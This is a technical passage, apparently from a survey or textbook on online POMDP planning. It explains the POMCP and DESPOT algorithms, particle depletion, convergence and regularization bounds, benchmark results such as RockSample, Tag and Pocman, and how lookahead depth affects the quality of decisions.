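If the timer had stopped after simulation 5, POMCP would have opened the left-hand door, because −45 is higher than −46. Chance alone doesn't explain this. A rollout that opens a random door ignores what the agent has just heard, so listening followed by a rollout is worth −46 on average, one point less than opening a door at once. In simulation 7, the history "listened, heard left" is already in the tree, so the search can begin to compare actions there. As more simulations open the opposite door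 or listen again, the average for listening climbs towards its true value of about +5.2. Until the tree is deep enough, the estimated value of listening depends on what the default policy does afterwards.

### Beliefs from the same simulations

POMCP avoids the sum over all states in Bayes' rule by reusing the particles in the tree. Suppose 1,000 simulations begin by listening, 500 with the tiger on the left and 500 with it on the right. The simulated agent hears the tiger on the left in about 425 of the first group and about 75 of the second. If the real agent then listens and hears the tiger on the left, the matching node holds about 500 particles, 85% of which have the tiger on the left. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but POMCP gets it by running the simulator, without needing the probabilities T and O.

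If the node holds too few particles, the planner can make more. It draws a state from the old belief, simulates the action that the agent took, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, note that this takes a lot of computation when the observation is improbable. If the observation has a probability of one in a thousand, making a thousand new particles takes about a million simulator calls.

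The tree may also hold no matching particle. If the planner simulates the agent's action 1,000 times, an observation with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing. If the agent then receives that observation, the planner has no belief to plan from. Researchers call the loss of useful particles depletion or deprivation, and it can also happen gradually. In Battleship, the hidden ships never move, so each shot can only eliminate particles. If 10,000 particles each held a different arrangement of ships and every shot ruled out half of those left, about one would remain after 13 shots, and it would probably be wrong.

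Silver and Veness dealt with this by adding altered copies of existing particles after each real step, one for every sixteen simulations. They swapped or moved ships in Battleship, and teleported one or two ghosts in a version of Pac-Man. They kept an altered Pac-Man state if it agreed with the latest observation, which is a weaker test than agreeing with the whole history. The resulting belief therefore depends partly on which alterations the programmer thought of. Thomas and colleagues mention simulating the process again from the initial belief as another remedy.

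Depletion still affects comparisons between planners. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) used POMCP as a baseline with 1,000 simulations per action. To keep POMCP competitive, the researchers gave it the true belief whenever an unseen observation left it without one, but a deployed system would not have access to the true belief.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Silver and Veness proved that, for a suitable c and a task of finite length, the averages in the tree converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. The proof treats each history as a state the agent can see. If the particles at the root come from the true belief, running the simulator on them produces each possible next history with the right probability. The search is then ordinary UCT, which applies UCB1 at every node of a tree, so Silver and Veness could use an earlier convergence theorem for UCT.

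The condition that simulations start from the true belief fails in practice after one step, because POMCP then has only a finite set of particles, some of which may be invented. Running more simulations from a wrong belief only improves the estimate of which action is best for that belief.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, also point out a gap in the earlier theorem's proof. It treats the returns at inner nodes too much like independent draws, but they depend on choices further down the tree, which change as the search learns. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to N(h)^¼ ÷ N(ha)^½, which grows faster than the logarithmic one as visits accumulate. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the result to actions with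 random outcomes, though setting the constants requires an estimate of how much better the best action is than the next best.

*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) does allow for an approximate belief. Its bound on the planner's loss includes a term for particle error that shrinks as the number of particles grows. But the analysis requires the search to choose actions inside the tree without using the results so far, which rules out UCB1. None of these results covers POMCP as people usually run it, with the logarithmic bonus and a belief made of particles, so the evidence for it is largely experimental.

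### Rocks, ships and ghosts

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on three problems, averaging results over 1,000 runs or as many as fitted into 12 hours. In RockSample, a rover on a square grid looks for valuable rocks. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good, and its sensor becomes less reliable with distance. Sampling a good rock earns 10 and sampling a bad one loses 10. RockSample (11,11) has an 11 by 11 grid and 11 rocks. They compared POMCP with SARSOP, a leading offline planner, and with a simpler online method that runs rollouts after each possible action and builds no tree.

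| Problem | States | POMCP, 1 second per action | Rollouts only, 1 second per action | SARSOP, about 1,000 seconds offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample (7,8) | 12,544 | 20.71 | 9.46 | 21.39 |
| RockSample (11,11) | 247,808 | 20.01 | 8.70 | 21.56 |
| RockSample (15,15) | 7,372,800 | 15.32 | 7.56 | no result |

On the (11,11) problem, POMCP reached 93% of SARSOP's score, and with four seconds per action it matched it. SARSOP received an exact description of the problem broken into separate variables, while POMCP received a list of preferred actions, such as sampling a rock that has looked good more often than bad. The scores also depend on the implementation and the machine. When Ye and colleagues later reran POMCP with a strict limit of one second, it scored 18.10 on the (11,11) problem and 12.23 on (15,15).

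Battleship on a 10 by 10 grid has about 10¹⁸ states. POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 shots sooner than random firing, and more than 25 shots sooner than the common human strategy of firing at random while avoiding squares that the rules exclude. Rollouts alone did nearly as well, so most of that advantage did not come from the tree. Silver and Veness attribute this to small differences in value between shots and very noisy returns.

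The tree helped more in Pocman, their version of Pac-Man, which has about 10⁵⁶ states and lets the player sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. With preferred actions, POMCP averaged over 300 points, compared with 230 for rollouts alone. Without preferred actions, the averages were 260 and 130. None of the other planners they considered could run on either of these larger problems, so the results show an improvement over rollouts but not how much a better policy could have scored.

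The simulator handles one state at a time, so a simulation step takes no longer in a problem with 10⁵⁶ states than in one with a thousand, if each state is equally quick to simulate. The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a problem is for POMCP.

### Ten positions on a bridge

Ye and colleagues designed the Bridge Crossing problem to make this point. A person tries to cross a narrow bridge in the dark, starting at one end but unsure of the exact position. The bridge's positions are numbered 0 to 9. Each move forward or backward carries a penalty of 1, except the final step off the far end, which carries none. The person can also call for rescue, which ends the attempt with a penalty of 20 plus the current position. There are no useful observations, so a plan is just a list of actions.

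The best plan is to keep walking, which gives a discounted total of −7.40. POMCP, with one second per step, scored −20.00, the penalty for calling for rescue at the start.

Its default policy was to call for rescue immediately. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a start at position 0, walking k steps and then calling gives a total of −20 − k × 0.95^k:

| Steps forward before calling | Total |
|---|---|
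| 0 | −20.00 |
| 1 | −20.95 |
| 2 | −21.81 |
| 5 | −23.87 |
| 9 | −25.67 |
| none (crosses the bridge) | −7.40 |

Each additional step looks worse than stopping, until the last one. Every early simulation ends in a rescue, so the averages favour staying near the start and UCB1 tries walking on less and less often. To discover the crossing, the search has to choose "forward" ten times in a row, even though earlier simulations count against it at those nodes. That one success would then be averaged with many failures.

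Ye and colleagues tried five values of the exploration constant c, from 1 to 10,000, and used the best, but POMCP still failed. They judge that increasing c helps only slightly. A program that listed every plan would find the right one, since there are fewer than 3¹¹ = 177,147 plans of up to ten actions, and Silver and Veness report running hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. DESPOT also found it with the same default policy, so POMCP's failure comes from how its search responds to misleading rollouts. A default policy of walking forward would have prevented the failure, but whoever writes it must already suspect that crossing is a good idea.

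Coquelin and Munos (2007) described this trap before POMCP existed, in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*. They studied a chain of D steps in which the agent can stop at any point, the reward for stopping falls with each step, and reaching the end gives the full reward of 1. Their proof contained an oversight, which Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. With the logarithmic bonus, the number of simulations UCT needs to reach the end can grow as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with D.

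The bonus that Shah and colleagues used to repair the convergence proof does better, but it still requires too many simulations. Orseau and Munos show that a bonus of that form needs at least 2^(2^m) simulations, where m is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D rounded down. For a chain of 33 steps, m is 10 and the minimum is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, while exhaustive search would examine only 2³³ paths, about nine billion. A planner can therefore be guaranteed to converge but have no realistic chance of doing so in the time available. Orseau and Munos add that the bounds would not apply to a search that never revisits a finished branch, which is possible when outcomes are certain.

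### When no observation comes twice

POMCP relies on simulations returning to the same histories. If an observation is a real number, such as a distance measured by a laser, the simulator almost never produces the same one twice. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) explain in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* that each simulation then starts a new branch below the first action, so the tree stays one layer deep.

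Progressive widening restores the depth by capping the number of observation branches below an action at kN^α, where N is the number of visits and k and α are constants set by the user. Once the cap is reached, simulations go down existing branches. But each branch still contains only the one particle that created it, so the search treats the hidden state as known from then on. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of this planner converges to the QMDP policy, which is optimal if all uncertainty disappears after the next action. Such a planner assigns no value to gathering information, and more computing time doesn't correct this.

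The planner POMCPOW puts many particles into each branch and weights each one by how likely it makes that branch's observation. Suppose a branch stands for a measured distance of 4 metres, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 metre. A particle at 4 metres gets a weight of 1 and a particle at 6 metres gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so if the branch holds only these two, the search continues from the first 88% of the time. To compute the weights, POMCPOW needs a formula for the relative probability of an observation, which plain POMCP does not need.

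In the experiments, each planner had one second per step, and the results were averaged over 1,000 simulations. In the Light Dark problem, an agent on a number line earns 100 for stopping at 0 and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else. Its position sensor is accurate only near 10, so it should first move away from the goal to find out where it is. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can locate its target with active sonar, but this alerts the target. In the lane-changing problem, a car has to cross three lanes among drivers whose habits are unknown.

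| Planner | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Lane changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| POMCP with widening only | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | not run |
| POMCP with observations sorted into bins | 61.1 | 28.0 | not run |

POMCP with widening scored almost the same as QMDP, as the theory predicts. Sorting the observations into bins is a simpler remedy, and Tan and Xu still use it in their 2026 planner. Binning gave the best score in Light Dark, where an observation is one number. A Sub Hunt observation is eight sonar readings, and even ten bins for each would make 100 million combinations, so two simulations would again rarely get the same one. In the lane-changing problem, the car learns about the other drivers just by watching them as it drives, and never has to give up reward for information. The difference between POMCPOW and POMCP with widening there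 was within the margin of error.

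## DESPOT: planning against a fixed sample of possible futures

DESPOT (Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree), which Somani, Ye and colleagues first published in 2013, draws all its random numbers before the search begins, whereas POMCP draws new ones for every simulation. DESPOT then compares every course of action on the same few hundred futures. This lets the planner calculate bounds on how well each action could do in those futures, but it can also produce a plan that works only for them.

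### Four futures for Tiger

A scenario consists of a start state, sampled from the current belief, and an infinite sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, the simulator takes the next number φ and applies a deterministic function g(s, a, φ), which returns the next state and observation for state s and action a. Averaged over all values of φ, the results have the probabilities given by T and O. Within a single scenario, however, a sequence of actions has exactly one outcome.

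In Tiger, the simulator could return the correct sound whenever the random number is below 0.85. Here are four scenarios for an agent that listens twice:

| Scenario | Tiger | Random numbers | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.62, 0.91 | left, right |
| 2 | left | 0.08, 0.47 | left, left |
| 3 | right | 0.33, 0.70 | right, right |
| 4 | right | 0.95, 0.12 | left, right |

Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Scenarios 1, 2 and 4 all produce that sound, so they share a node in the tree, and a policy must take the same action in all three. Opening the right-hand door would score +10 in scenarios 1 and 2 and −100 in scenario 4, an average of −26.7. Sharing nodes stops the planner from using the tiger's position in each scenario, as hindsight optimization does by planning for each scenario separately.

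Only scenario 3 produces a first sound from the right. The tiger is on the right in that scenario, so opening the left-hand door appears to be worth +10, but the true value of opening it after one sound is −6.5. Four scenarios are too few, and Ye and colleagues normally used 500. But the same error can occur in a large tree at any node that only a few scenarios reach.

### A sparser tree

With |A| actions and |Z| observations, a full belief tree has (|A||Z|)^D nodes at depth D. DESPOT keeps all |A|^D sequences of actions, but each sequence has only one outcome per scenario, so K scenarios give at most |A|^D × K nodes at that depth. With 5 actions, 30 observations, 500 scenarios and a depth of 3, the full tree has 150³ = 3,375,000 nodes at the bottom, and the DESPOT tree has at most 5³ × 500 = 62,500.

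At a depth of 10, the figures are about 6 × 10²¹ and 5 billion. DESPOT draws K scenarios once for the whole tree, whereas the sparse sampling of Kearns and colleagues draws C new outcomes at every node, so its tree still widens by a factor of C with each level.

The number of nodes still grows exponentially with depth because the tree contains every action. Five billion nodes are far too many to search in the one second available for a decision, and Ye and colleagues allowed a depth of up to 90. Their planner therefore builds only the parts of the tree that seem likely to affect the decision.

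### Searching between two bounds

At every node, the planner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best value that any policy could achieve from there in the sampled scenarios. The lower bound starts as the average return of a default policy, since the best policy cannot do worse than that. The upper bound starts from something optimistic, such as the value the agent could obtain if it could see the state. The search then runs as follows:

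1. Draw K scenarios from the current belief and create a root node with its two bounds.
2. Starting at the root, take the action with the highest upper bound, then follow the observation branch with the most excess uncertainty. Repeat this down to the edge of the tree.
3. Add a child node there for each action and each observation that the scenarios produce, and calculate the bounds of the new nodes. Continue downwards until the depth limit, or until no excess uncertainty remains.
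4. Go back up the path and recalculate both bounds at each node with Bellman's equation.
5. Return to step 2, unless the bounds at the root have met or time has run out. Execute the root action with the highest lower bound, or the default policy's action if that has a higher value.

Excess uncertainty compares the gap between a node's bounds with that node's share of the gap at the root:

E(b′) = ε(b′) − (number of scenarios at b′ ÷ K) × ξ × ε(b₀)

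Here ε(b₀) is the gap at the root and ε(b′) is the gap at the node, weighted by discounting and by the fraction of scenarios that reach it. The constant ξ, which Ye and colleagues set to 0.95, determines the target reduction in the root gap for each pass. Suppose the root gap is 10. A branch with 100 of the 500 scenarios then has an allowance of 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9. If its weighted gap is 3, its excess is 1.1. A branch with 20 scenarios and a weighted gap of 0.5 has an excess of 0.12, so the search goes to the first branch.

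An unexplored action keeps a high upper bound until exploration lowers it. This is why DESPOT found the far end in Bridge Crossing even though its default policy made every shorter walk look bad.

Ye and colleagues prove that when time runs out, the planner's policy falls short of the best one in the full sampled tree by at most the gap at the root, plus any error in the initial upper bounds. POMCP provides no comparable bound. Even a gap of zero means only that the planner has found the best policy for its 500 sampled scenarios.

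After each real observation, the planner updates its belief with a standard particle filter, which weights each particle by the probability of the observation and then resamples. It then draws K new scenarios and builds a new tree.

### Fifty readings, five scenarios each

Ye and colleagues designed a small problem called Adventurer to show how a planner can overfit, or fit its policy to chance features of the sample. An adventurer starts in the leftmost of five cells, and a treasure lies in the rightmost. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which incurs a penalty of 10 and ends the attempt. The treasure is worth between 101 and 150, and a sensor reports its value at each step, correctly 70% of the time. The discount factor is 0.95.

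The best policy is to stay put and score 0. The adventurer has a one-in-sixteen chance of surviving the four moves to the treasure. Even if the adventurer knew that the treasure was worth 150, the trip's expected discounted total would be about −1.4. For a treasure of average value, the trip would break even if the chance of damage fell only slightly, to about 46% per move.

In one version, the treasure is worth either 101 or 150, so the sensor has two possible readings. In the other, the treasure can have any whole-number value from 101 to 150, so there are fifty possible readings. Ye and colleagues built 1,000 complete trees for each version, using 500 scenarios per tree. The computed action was always to stay when there were two possible readings, but it was to move right about half the time when there were fifty.

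The first move wrecks the vehicle in about half of the 500 scenarios, leaving about 250. With two possible sensor readings, these split into groups of about 125, but with fifty, the groups have only about five scenarios each. In a group of five, there is a 19% chance that the next move wrecks the vehicle in at most one scenario. Driving on therefore looks much safer than it is in nine or ten of the fifty branches. The resulting plan is to continue in those branches and stop in the others, as if the sensor reading could predict the damage, which makes the first move look worthwhile. Getting groups of 125 with fifty readings would require 12,500 scenarios.

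### A price on every decision

The remedy is to charge for the size of the policy. DESPOT looks for the policy π that maximizes

V̂(π) − λ|π|

where V̂(π) is the policy's average return over the sampled scenarios and |π| is the number of decisions in its policy tree. Where the tree ends, the agent follows the default policy, which adds nothing to the size. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization.

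Suppose λ = 0.1 and 5 of the 500 scenarios reach a branch. Ignoring discounting, one extra decision there must raise the average return within the branch by at least 0.1 × 500 ÷ 5 = 10. In a branch with 250 scenarios, 0.2 is enough. The planner therefore uses the default policy where it has little evidence for doing anything else.

In the fifty-reading version of Adventurer, the average discounted reward was −6.06 without the penalty and 0, the optimal value, with it. In Pocman, which has 1,024 possible observations, the penalty raised the score from 270 to 318. The penalty made little difference in problems with few observations. Ye and colleagues used separate trial runs to choose λ for each problem from five values between 0 and 10. Zero was the best value for all three sizes of RockSample.

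The penalty can also stop the planner from preparing for unusual observations. Such an observation may require a different response, but few scenarios will contain it, so the planner will plan that response only if the apparent benefit is large.

### What the guarantee requires

Ye and colleagues derived the penalty from a theorem about how far the planner's policy can fall short of another policy. Shift all the rewards so that none is negative, and let M be the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the most that any policy could earn in total. Let π be any policy at the current belief, and π̂ the policy that maximizes the regularized value, with λ set by a formula in the theorem. For any α and τ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − τ:

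V(π̂) ≥ [(1 − α) ÷ (1 + α)] V(π) − [M ÷ (1 + α)] × { [ln(8/τ) + |π| ln(KD|A||Z|)] ÷ (αK) + (1 − α)[√(2 ln(2/τ) ÷ K) + γ^D] }

In words, the planner does nearly as well as π if the number of scenarios is large compared with the number of decisions in π. The number of observations has only a logarithmic effect. The pursuit problem Tag has 30 observations and its harder version, Laser Tag, has about 1.5 million, but ln(KD|A||Z|) rises only from 15.7 to 26.5. The term γ^D covers rewards beyond the depth limit and is about 1% for a discount factor of 0.95 and a depth of 90.

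If the optimal policy needs many decisions, using it as the comparison policy makes the subtracted term so large that the bound is useless. A smaller, slightly worse policy may then give a better bound, so the guarantee is strong only where some small policy is close to optimal.

The bound also requires many scenarios to be useful. Since V(π) is at most M and α(1 − α) is at most ¼, the right-hand side can be positive only if K is more than 4|π| ln(KD|A||Z|). With 500 scenarios in Tag, this limits π to seven decisions. For larger policies the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because no policy can score less than zero after the shift. A ten-decision policy requires about 40,000 scenarios to bring the guaranteed loss down to roughly a fifth of M.

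The penalty used in practice is also far smaller than the theoretical one. For Tag, the theorem's formula gives a λ of at least 50 per decision, while a successful tag earns 10. Ye and colleagues used 0.01. The theorem gives a good reason to penalize large policies, but the evidence that DESPOT works with 500 scenarios comes from experiments.

### The compact plan comes back

Replanning removes the need to write a complete contingent plan, but the size of such a plan still affects the theorem's guarantee. If a good policy needs a different continuation after every observation, |π| grows exponentially with the number of steps, and K has to grow with it. The thirty-step tree with two observations per step has about a billion decisions. For a problem with three actions, K would have to exceed 100 billion scenarios before the theorem guaranteed anything about matching that tree.

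The requirement is still weaker than already having a compact plan, because the planner can benefit if a small policy exists, even if no one has identified it. That policy also only has to cover the steps from the current belief to the depth limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a planner may do well on a task where no small policy comes close to the optimum. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of scenarios can be exponentially large in the worst case, but suggest that such cases may be uncommon.

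Compactness here refers to a tree, which is a demanding standard. The graph for the resetting version of Tiger has only a few nodes, but the equivalent tree repeats them along every branch, with up to 1,023 decisions in ten steps. A small graph therefore doesn't guarantee that the theorem's condition holds.

In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a compact plan from DESPOT. Their program queries DESPOT for its action after various histories and builds a finite-state controller, a graph like the one for Tiger, that matches those actions. Another program, Storm, then calculates the probability that this controller keeps the system safe. If the probability is too low, Storm returns a set of paths that lead to failure. The first program searches these paths for a point where the controller's action differs from DESPOT's, corrects the controller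 and repeats the check. The procedure is certain to succeed only if DESPOT's implicit policy is safe enough and can be written as a finite graph.

The method produced verified controllers for most of the test problems within the ten-minute limit. Their sizes varied greatly and were a poor indication of how large a plan each task needed. In one card game, the player draws from a small deck containing one duplicated card and has to guess which card is duplicated. With three different cards, the controller learned from DESPOT had 29 nodes, while PAYNT, a tool that tries controllers of increasing size, met the same threshold with two nodes. With four cards, the learned controller had 356 nodes and PAYNT found none in time, and with five cards both methods failed.

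Another test required a robot on a 20 by 20 grid to avoid holes with a probability above 0.5. The method based on querying DESPOT failed on all five grids, while PAYNT found a single-node controller for four of them.

Storm's result applies to the extracted controller, not to DESPOT in operation. Chakraborty and colleagues stored DESPOT's first answer to each query because a second search could give a different one. They note that the final controller may differ from DESPOT's policy. An operator would have to run the controller instead of DESPOT to benefit from the verification.

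*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) describes an offline method that computes a policy graph for the Laser Tag problem, giving people a plan they can inspect. The method performs competitively with online planners, including DESPOT, that had three seconds per step.

### Four planners at one second per step

Ye and colleagues compared DESPOT with the offline planner SARSOP and two other online planners, POMCP and AEMS2. AEMS2, an earlier method, searches a belief tree using exact beliefs. Each online planner had one second per step. In the test problem Tag, a robot chases a target that it can see only when both are in the same cell. The reward is −1 for each move, +10 for a successful tag and −10 for a failed attempt. In Laser Tag, the robot must also work out its own position from eight noisy distance readings.

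| Problem | SARSOP (offline) | AEMS2 | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | −6.03 | −6.41 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag | no result | no result | −19.58 | −8.45 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 21.47 | 20.89 | 16.80 | 20.93 |
| RockSample (11,11) | 21.56 | no result | 18.10 | 21.75 |
| RockSample (15,15) | no result | no result | 12.23 | 18.64 |
| Pocman | no result | no result | 294 | 318 |

SARSOP had the highest score on Tag and on the smallest RockSample problem, although its lead on Tag was within the margin of error. SARSOP and DESPOT were effectively tied on RockSample (11,11). These results give little reason to replan for a higher score when an offline planner can handle the problem. DESPOT's advantage over SARSOP was that it could still run on the larger problems.

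DESPOT is harder to compare with POMCP, because POMCP scored lower in this run than in Silver and Veness's original tests. Their POMCP score of 20.71 on RockSample (7,8) is almost level with DESPOT's 20.93. On RockSample (15,15), DESPOT scored well above both the new POMCP result and the original 15.32.

In Laser Tag, a robot that keeps moving and never tags the target scores about −20, so POMCP achieved almost nothing. But its default policy was cruder than DESPOT's, which explains an unknown part of the difference. DESPOT's own result is surprising because, with 1.5 million possible observations and 500 scenarios, nearly every scenario has its own branch after one step, and within such a branch the planner can act as if it knew the state. Ye and colleagues identify large observation spaces as a major difficulty for DESPOT and note that common sensors such as cameras and laser range finders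 produce them.

DESPOT again outperformed POMCP in later tests by Hoerger and colleagues, but it is no longer the fastest planner. *HyP-DESPOT* (2018) divided the search between processor cores and a graphics card. In Hoerger and colleagues' grid-crossing task, DESPOT reached the goal in 75% of runs, POMCP in 21%, and their own graphics-card planner in 94%. In their rock-collecting task, that planner scored 31.1 with 0.01 seconds per step, while DESPOT scored 27.9 with 10 seconds.

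### Dangers missing from the sample

A fixed sample may contain no instance of a rare event. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 scenarios includes it, in which case the planner treats it as impossible. If exactly one scenario includes it, the planner's estimate is twice the actual probability. Drawing new scenarios at every step gives the planner more chances to sample the accident, but the agent may already have taken the action that exposed it to the danger.

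In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car hitting a pedestrian, which is improbable but very serious. Their version of DESPOT draws important scenarios more often than they naturally occur and gives them correspondingly less weight. If the planner draws the one-in-a-thousand accident 10% of the time, about 50 of the 500 scenarios contain it, each with a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01. The expected cost stays the same, but the estimate varies much less from one sample to the next.

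Luo and colleagues prove that a version of the original guarantee still holds for any reasonable choice of sampling probabilities. Choosing them well takes detailed knowledge of the task, so they also propose a way to learn the probabilities offline. However it samples, the planner can't account for a danger that is missing from the simulator.

### A golf cart in a crowd

In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) used DESPOT on the golf cart mentioned at the start. The hidden part of the state is where each pedestrian intends to go. The cart keeps a belief over possible destinations, such as a bus stop or a shop entrance, and updates it as people move. A separate path planner steers, while DESPOT chooses whether to accelerate, maintain speed or slow down.

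DESPOT ran three times a second, with a horizon of 90 steps, and tracked up to six pedestrians. Even with positions rounded to half a metre, the model had about 10³¹ possible observations. The top speed was 1.5 metres per second, and an emergency brake engaged if anyone came within half a metre.

In one test, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. The cart kept slowing down even after "standing still" became the most likely intention in its belief, because the man might still have walked in front of it. It accelerated past him once little uncertainty remained. A planner that acted only on the most likely intention would have accelerated earlier.

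Bai and colleagues could not test different controllers on the same crowd, so they compared them in simulation, using recorded pedestrian movements in more than 10,000 trials. They defined a near miss as coming within half a metre of someone while moving at more than one metre per second. The near-miss rate was 0.43% with DESPOT and 1.92% with a simple controller that reacted to the nearest pedestrian. DESPOT also reached the destination faster, in 38.6 seconds on average against 48.4. The recorded pedestrians could not respond to the cart, and Bai and colleagues call the simple controller's model very weak. The simple controller was also DESPOT's default policy, so the difference shows how much the search added.

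Splitting the work between a path planner and a speed planner kept the number of actions to three. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (Gupta, Aladum and colleagues, 2026) tested the same split on a simulated robot that had to meet a moving person in a crowd, using a version of DESPOT for the search. With few people around, the split planner did about as well as one that searched over steering and speed together. In the densest crowds, of up to 200 people, its rate of safe meetings was 31 percentage points lower and it took 44% longer. Because the search covered only speed, it could extend further into the future, but it could not include steering around people.

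## How far the planner looks ahead and what it assumes beyond

Every receding-horizon planner has to stop its search at some depth and assign a value to what comes after. In a belief tree, these values belong to the leaves, the beliefs where the search stops. They may come from a default policy, an offline computation or a trained neural network, or they may be zero. A deeper search usually makes the leaf values matter less, but it takes more computation and sometimes leads to worse actions.

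### What wrong leaf values can cost

Suppose a planner searches D steps exactly, and every leaf value is within e of the best value achievable from there. Discounting shrinks an error to at most γ^D e by the time it reaches the root. The planner may overrate one action by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so its choice can be worse than the best by up to 2γ^D e. It can repeat the mistake at every step. The discounted sum of these losses gives the standard bound:

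loss ≤ 2γ^D e ÷ (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is 40 × 0.95^D × e. This is about 24 times the leaf error for a ten-step search, and it falls below the leaf error only at 72 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20 in total. If the planner also gives every leaf a value of 10 because it has no better estimate, the leaf error can be as large as 10, and the bound for ten steps allows a loss of about 240. The bound stays above 20, the largest possible loss, until the search is 59 steps deep.

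The bound is so loose because it is calculated for the case where the errors always favour the wrong action. If every leaf value is too high by the same amount, and every action leads to leaves at the same depth, the planner's choices don't change, but the bound still includes the full error.

### Two sounds or three

The version of Tiger in which opening a door ends the game shows how lookahead depth affects a single decision. The discount factor is 0.95, and leaf values are zero, so nothing beyond the horizon counts. The agent has heard the tiger on the left twice and believes with probability 0.97 that it is there. Opening the right-hand door is worth 6.68 at any depth.

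A one-step planner values listening at −1 and opens the door. A two-step planner also considers what it could do after a third sound. With a probability of 0.829 the sound comes from the left again, the belief rises to 0.995, and the door is worth 9.40. With a probability of 0.171 it comes from the right, and the belief drops back to 0.85. Only one step then remains, and the best use of it is to listen again for −1. Listening is therefore worth

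−1 + 0.95 × (0.829 × 9.40 − 0.171 × 1) = 6.24

which is still less than 6.68. A three-step planner has two steps left after the contradictory sound. It can listen once more and open the door if the sound comes from the left, which raises the value of that branch from −1 to

−1 + 0.95 × (0.745 × 6.678 − 0.255 × 1) = 3.48

Listening at a belief of 0.97 is now worth −1 + 0.95 × (0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × 3.48) = 6.97, so the planner listens. The shorter searches undervalued listening because they ended before the agent could recover from a contradictory clue.

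The three-step planner waits until it has heard three more sounds from one side than the other, which is the optimal policy here. Starting from a belief of 0.5, its average reward is 3.77, compared with 3.30 for the one-step and two-step planners. The optimal values at the leaves lie between 3.77 and 10, so the leaf error is up to 10 and the three-step bound on the loss is 343, although the actual loss is zero.

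### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why lookahead usually does much better than the bound. One-step lookahead is a step of Newton's method applied to Bellman's equation, whose unknown is the value function. Newton's method starts from a guess, replaces the curve with its tangent at that point, and solves the resulting linear equation. In lookahead, choosing the best actions for some guessed leaf values fixes a policy. Bellman's equation for a fixed policy is linear, and its solution is the policy's actual value. Near the solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step, so a small error in the leaf values becomes a much smaller loss.

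The x + u system from model predictive control makes this concrete. Remove the input limits, let each step cost x² + u², and use no discounting. The lowest possible total cost is then 1.618x². A planner with one-step lookahead does as follows:

| Assumed cost after the first step | Input it chooses | Total cost it really incurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| x² | −0.5x | 1.667x² |
| 1.5x² | −0.6x | 1.619x² |
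| 10x² | −0.91x | 1.842x² |

Changing the assumption from x² to 1.5x² cuts the leaf error about fivefold and the loss almost fiftyfold. Even an assumption six times too high adds only 14% to the cost. An assumption of zero fails completely, because moving then has no benefit in the planner's calculation. Bertsekas describes this as starting outside the region where Newton's method converges, and longer lookahead enlarges that region. With zero at the leaves, a two-step search makes the same choices as the planner in the second row of the table, and a three-step search matches the third row. The three-step search comes within 0.1% of the optimum with no estimate of the future beyond those steps. The standard bound for this problem is infinite because nothing is discounted.

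Bertsekas also cites a stronger result, that a long enough lookahead is exactly optimal, however bad the leaf values are, if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the discount factor is below 1. By the reasoning behind the bound, leaf errors can't change a choice once 2γ^D e is smaller than the narrowest gap in value between a best action and the next best. A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs, and at some of them two actions are almost tied, so there may be no narrowest gap, but a wrong choice between nearly tied actions loses little value.

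According to the same account, a planner can save work by replacing random events with typical values, but only from the second step onwards. If it also simplifies the first step, the search is no longer a Newton step and the argument fails.

### What a default policy contributes

A default policy can supply better leaf values than zero. In Tiger, the default can be the mediocre policy that the one-step planner followed, which opens a door after a lead of two sounds and earns 4.53 from a belief of 0.85. At a belief of 0.97, a one-step search with this policy's values at its leaves gives listening a value of 7.14 and opening 6.68, so it follows the optimal policy, as does a three-step search with leaf values of zero.

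The same pattern appears in much larger systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained a neural network that can choose a chess move instantly, but Bertsekas notes that the program plays much better when it searches ahead and uses the network to evaluate positions.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect for DESPOT by changing its default policy and its initial upper bounds. An uninformed upper bound assumes the largest possible reward at every step. The informed bound in Tag and Laser Tag is the value the robot could get if it saw the state, and in Pocman it is a hand-written estimate.

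| Problem and default policy | Default policy alone | DESPOT, uninformed bound | DESPOT, informed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocman: always go north | −1,254 | −82 | −8 |
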